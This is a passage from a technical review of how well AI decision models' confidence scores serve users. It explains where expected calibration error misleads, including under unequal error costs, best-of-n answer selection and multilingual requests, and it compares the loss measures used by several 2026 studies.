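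After scaling, Laya has the lowest ECE of all the decision models, although it does no better than guessing. It gives every option a low probability and is almost always wrong, so its confidence matches its accuracy. It is similar to the base-rate predictor, which does well on ECE for the same reason.

ECE can also be misleading when two models are equally accurate. Jev and Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary language model, were both right about 73% of the time on 2,000 decisions about business workflows. Qwen's forecasts were the probabilities it assigned to the options. Jev had the lower ECE, 0.033 compared with 0.061, but at an error rate of 5%, a user could have accepted 42% of Qwen's answers and only 13% of Jev's.

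On four social-science tasks, scaling reduced Jev's ECE from 0.251 to 0.038 but, like any post-processing, could not add information. Jev's accuracy on these tasks was between 50% and 66%, and almost none of its answers were acceptable at 5% error.

### Whom a low ECE protects

These studies compute ECE from the probability of the top option, so it tests confidence calibration, which protects users who lose the same amount from every wrong answer. In many software decisions, some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a model sorts security reports into "harmless", "routine" and "urgent". In one group of reports it gives these options probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, but the true frequencies are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The top option is right as often as predicted, so the ECE is zero. Suppose a company loses 20 by ignoring an urgent report and 1 by having a person read any report. Based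 on the model's probabilities, it expects to lose an average of 0.2 per report by ignoring this group, but it actually loses an average of 2.

*TypedBench* (2026) measures this kind of loss by comparing two ways of using a model's output. One is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss under the model's probabilities, and the other is to take the model's top answer. If taking the top answer leads to a lower loss, the user has regret for trusting the probabilities. In a phishing test, a missed attack counts as a loss of 20 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, so the software should flag any email with a phishing probability above about 0.05. On 3,000 new emails, trusting Jev's probabilities led to a loss 1,540 higher per 10,000 decisions than taking its top answer. The extra loss came from a single email template, though, and might not recur with others. On another question, trusting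 the probabilities raised the loss from 1,080 to 2,300.

Underconfidence can produce this result. If a model gives ordinary emails a 6% chance of being attacks when the true rate is 0.1%, the software flags them all. Each flag incurs a loss of 1, whereas ignoring one of these emails would incur an average loss of 0.02.

*TUPLE-Bench* (2026) also has a test in which the system picks the action with the lowest expected cost. The test fixes the cost of each action for each true category in advance, and one of the actions is a general inspection.

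Even when all mistakes cost the same, a low ECE may not protect someone with an extreme threshold. Brom and Weigang tested this on Portuguese requests to a voice assistant, each with five possible intents. If a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews by a person, the software should act only when its probability is above 0.9. With that threshold, Jev cost 0.248 reviews per request, compared with 1 for reviewing everything. If a wrong action costs as much as 100 reviews, the threshold rises to 0.99. With that threshold, the multilingual version of Laya cost 3.04 reviews per request. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.110 to 0.045 and its cost to 1.28, but reviewing everything would still have cost less.

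Rounding to two decimals also limits Jev's probabilities, since 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 upwards. In the Portuguese test, 728 of 1,000 answers had a probability of 1.00, and four of them were wrong. If a wrong action is as bad as 1,000 reviews, acting on these answers has an average loss of about 5.5 reviews per answer, and the user cannot pick out the safer answers.

Geuter and colleagues' own software distorts probabilities more severely. It moves any yes-or-no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to the nearer of 0.199 and 0.801. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the user in the worked example should check it, which incurs a loss of 1. But the software raises the probability to 0.801, so the user acts without checking and expects a loss of 0.60, when the average loss is actually 1.20.

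### Choosing a threshold from a sample

Developers who don't know their costs may instead aim for a certain accuracy, such as 95% among the answers that the software accepts. They can use a sample with known answers to choose a threshold, but the lowest threshold that reaches the target in that sample is about as likely to miss the target on new cases as to meet it.

Brom and Weigang simulated this in 190 combinations of model, data and target. They counted a method as failing if its threshold missed the target in clearly more than 5% of samples. The obvious method failed in 147 combinations, while Learn then Test, an established statistical method, failed in none. Learn then Test starts from the highest threshold and lowers it only as long as a test rules out an accuracy below the target. The software decides fewer cases alone under this method. With Jev, the average was 478 in 1,000, compared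 with 659 under the obvious method.

The guarantee covers only cases like those in the sample. When Brom and Weigang tried the thresholds on further requests from the same dataset, Learn then Test failed in two of six cases.

### When a system picks the most confident answer

Software often does more with the probabilities than compare them to a threshold. It may collect several answers to a problem, have a decision model estimate the chance that each is right, and return the answer with the highest estimate. Zhuang and colleagues found that selecting answers this way can make calibrated probabilities wrong.

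Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard. All answers to easy problems are right, and all answers to hard ones are wrong. The decision model gives a 0.9 probability of being right to nine in ten answers to easy problems and one in ten answers to hard problems. It gives the rest 0.1. The model is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers at 0.9 are right and 10% of those at 0.1 are right.

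Now the system collects ten answers to each problem and returns one with the highest probability. For an easy problem, the returned answer almost certainly has a probability of 0.9. For a hard problem, the chance that at least one of ten wrong answers has a probability of 0.9 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Of the returned answers at 0.9, only 1/(1 + 0.65), or about 61%, are right. The user from the worked example acts on these answers, expecting a loss of 0.30, but loses 1.18 on average, more than the loss of 1 from checking.

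Calibration fails here because it applies to all the answers given a probability of 0.9, while the user sees only those chosen over other answers. The more answers the system collects for a hard problem, the more likely it is that a wrong one will have a high probability.

Zhuang and colleagues observed the same effect with their 9-billion-parameter model. Of single answers with a stated probability between 80% and 90%, 92% were right, but when the system returned the best of 32 answers, only 78% in that range were right. They also tested 113 pairs of models, in which one model writes answers and the other judges them. After ordinary calibration on single answers, the stated probabilities for the best of 16 answers were too high in 111 pairs. When a statistical test on single answers had approved a threshold for an error rate of 5%, the error rate among selected answers exceeded 5% in 44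 of 67 pairs, but it never did when the test used selected answers.

Their remedy is to calibrate on the answers that the whole system returns and to include the information it used to select them, which in the example is the other nine probabilities. An easy problem usually has about nine answers at 0.9 and a hard problem has about one, so this count separates the two kinds almost perfectly. Zhuang and colleagues prove that probabilities stay correct after selection if they are correct given everything that affects the selection. Across 184 settings, their method reduced the largest gap between average confidence and accuracy from 20.5 points to 2.7. On unfamiliar datasets, gaps of up to 6.1 points remained.

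Sending only doubtful cases to a slower model has a similar effect. An answer given a probability of 0.9 after reasoning may be less reliable if the model was unsure at first. On a set of difficult decisions in Chinese, thresholds were meant to limit errors to 5%, but about 28% of the accepted answers that the 4-billion-parameter model reached after reasoning were wrong. A system can meet an error limit on average and still exceed it on these answers, because its direct answers are more accurate.

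### One threshold for 51 languages

The same averaging can hide poor service to speakers of a particular language. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The question and its 59 options stayed in English. A request counted as handled automatically if the model gave its top option a probability of at least 0.9.

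OpenAI's model handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. All three models handled a larger share of requests in English than in any other language. More frequent mistakes in the other languages explain only part of the gap, because even among requests that a model classified correctly in both English and another language, it handled the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

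ECE did not reveal this gap for OpenAI's model. In each language, ECE was within 1.8 points of its English value, while the share of requests handled was up to 32 points lower than in English. A model can be calibrated in two languages but less able to tell right answers from wrong ones in one of them.

If a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews, the right threshold for calibrated probabilities is 0.9. With OpenAI's model, the software handled 59% of English requests without review and got 5.1% of those wrong, so the cost per request is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.051 × 10, or 0.71 reviews. In Javanese, it handled 27% and got 8.1% of those wrong, so the cost is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.081 × 10, or 0.95 reviews, which saves almost nothing over reviewing every request. If only 5% of a company's requests are in Javanese, the software still handles 57% of all requests, so the problem barely shows in the average.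 Multicalibration across languages would calibrate the probabilities within each language but would not make them more informative.

Yao and colleagues also gave each language its own threshold, fitted to an error rate of 5%. The share of requests handled was still 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher for English than the average for the other languages. Translating the requests into English worked better, reducing the gap on correctly classified requests to between 0.8 and 1.4 points at the common threshold of 0.9. With thresholds fitted to 5% error, the gap after translation was still 6.7 to 13.7 points.

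Yao and colleagues also found the gap with requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, so it is not just a result of using requests originally written in English. All three models handled human translations of these requests into English more often than the originals, by 25.0 to 33.4 points.

Brom and Weigang found the opposite problem with Jev, which had only five options to choose from and accepted nearly everything. They used English requests to choose a threshold that would give 95% accuracy on accepted answers. The threshold reliably kept that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language versions, although Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in all of them. In English, 96.2% of accepted answers were right, so a drop of just over one percentage point was enough to miss the target. Averaging across languages can also hide a shortfall in one of them. If 90% of accepted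 requests are in English and 10% are in a language where only 87% are right, overall accuracy is still 95.3%.

### Which losses the studies measure

Most of these studies go beyond ECE, but they measure different parts of a user's loss.

| Study | Decision-based measures | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Brom and Weigang | cost per request; accuracy and share of accepted answers | mistakes with unequal costs |
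| Rafe and Das | share accepted at a given error rate; accuracy for the price of calling a second model | the cost of a wrong decision |
| Yao and colleagues | share handled and error rate in each language | the cost of passing a request to a person |
| Zhuang and colleagues | share accepted and error rate after selection or routing | the costs of errors and reviews |
| *TypedBench* | cost of trusting the probabilities compared with taking the top answer | users with costs other than those it specifies |
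| Geuter and colleagues | none; the main score combines accuracy with calibration, mostly ECE | users' losses |

None of these measures gives the loss of the worst-off user in a class, which the CDL gives for yes-or-no outcomes. However, Brom and Weigang, and Rafe and Das, have released the models' answers to individual requests, so developers can apply their own loss functions to the same data.
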